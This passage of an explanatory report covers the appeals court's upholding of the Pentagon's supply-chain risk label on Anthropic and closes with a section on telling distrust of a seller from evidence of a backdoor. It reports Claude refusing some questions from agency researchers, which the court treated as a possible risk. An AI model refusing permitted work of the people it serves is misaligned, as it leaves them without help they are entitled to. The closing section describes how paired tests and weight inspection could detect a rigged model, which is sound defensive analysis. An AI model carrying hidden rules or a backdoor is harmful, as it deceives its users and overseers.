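The appeals court for the District of Columbia had refused in April to suspend that designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that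 these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

The difference between the laws explains much of the split. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the second law covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no hostile intent. On that reading, ordinary safety training can count as manipulation if it might stop the model from doing what the government needs. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malice.

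The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The appeals court found that the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

Lin and the appeals court also gave different weight to the same incidents. Claude had refused to answer some questions from one agency's researchers. In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice in this. The appeals court thought it didn't matter whether anyone meant harm, and that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths.

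The government's strongest argument concerns future models. At the May hearing, Katsas said that the Pentagon would need a new model within months, so it hardly mattered whether Anthropic could alter the current one (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A buyer can reasonably refuse to depend on such a supplier.

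Barring other companies from using the supplier in their defence work is much harder to justify when ending the contract might have been enough. Anthropic's lawyer made this argument in court, and the government answered that it had to act quickly. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the majority's reading could reach far beyond AI. The firm asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would be a supply-chain risk.

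Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Rehearings are rare, so this is far from certain.

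Until the court decides, Pentagon contracting officers can order companies to keep Anthropic's products out of their work for the department. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove them without specific written direction, and may still be able to use Claude in unrelated business.

### Distrust of a seller and evidence of a backdoor

On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. As quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said its terms of service forbid uses the Pentagon needs, such as battlefield management and weapons development. That list is broader than the two restrictions in the court record. He didn't mention a backdoor in the quoted remarks, and neither ruling found that Claude contained one.

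A quarrel over terms is a good reason to doubt that a supplier will meet the buyer's needs. It is weak evidence that the supplier has hidden something in its product. A buyer can express the strength of evidence $E$ as a ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{rigged}\mid E)}{P(\text{honest}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{rigged})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{rigged})}{P(E\mid \text{honest})}.$$

If a buyer starts with a 1% suspicion that a model is rigged, and a rigging seller is twice as likely as an honest one to quarrel in public, a public quarrel would raise that suspicion to about 2%. The factor of two may be too high, since a seller with something to hide has good reason to avoid attention. A failed paired test would be stronger evidence. If the test flags 80% of models with the kind of rigging it is designed to catch and 5% of honest models, such a rigged model is 16 times as likely to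 fail as an honest one. One failure would then raise the 1% suspicion to about 14%, and a second independent failure would raise it to about 72%.

Distrust can still help a buyer decide how much to test. The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned update would have justified additional secret tests of each new version, an inspection of its weights or a comparison with another company's model. The record before Lin contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's existing tests would fail to find a hidden bias. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with a model whose seller accepts all lawful uses, it will settle the argument over terms but will still have to test the new model for hidden rules, because a seller can agree to every term and rig the model anyway.
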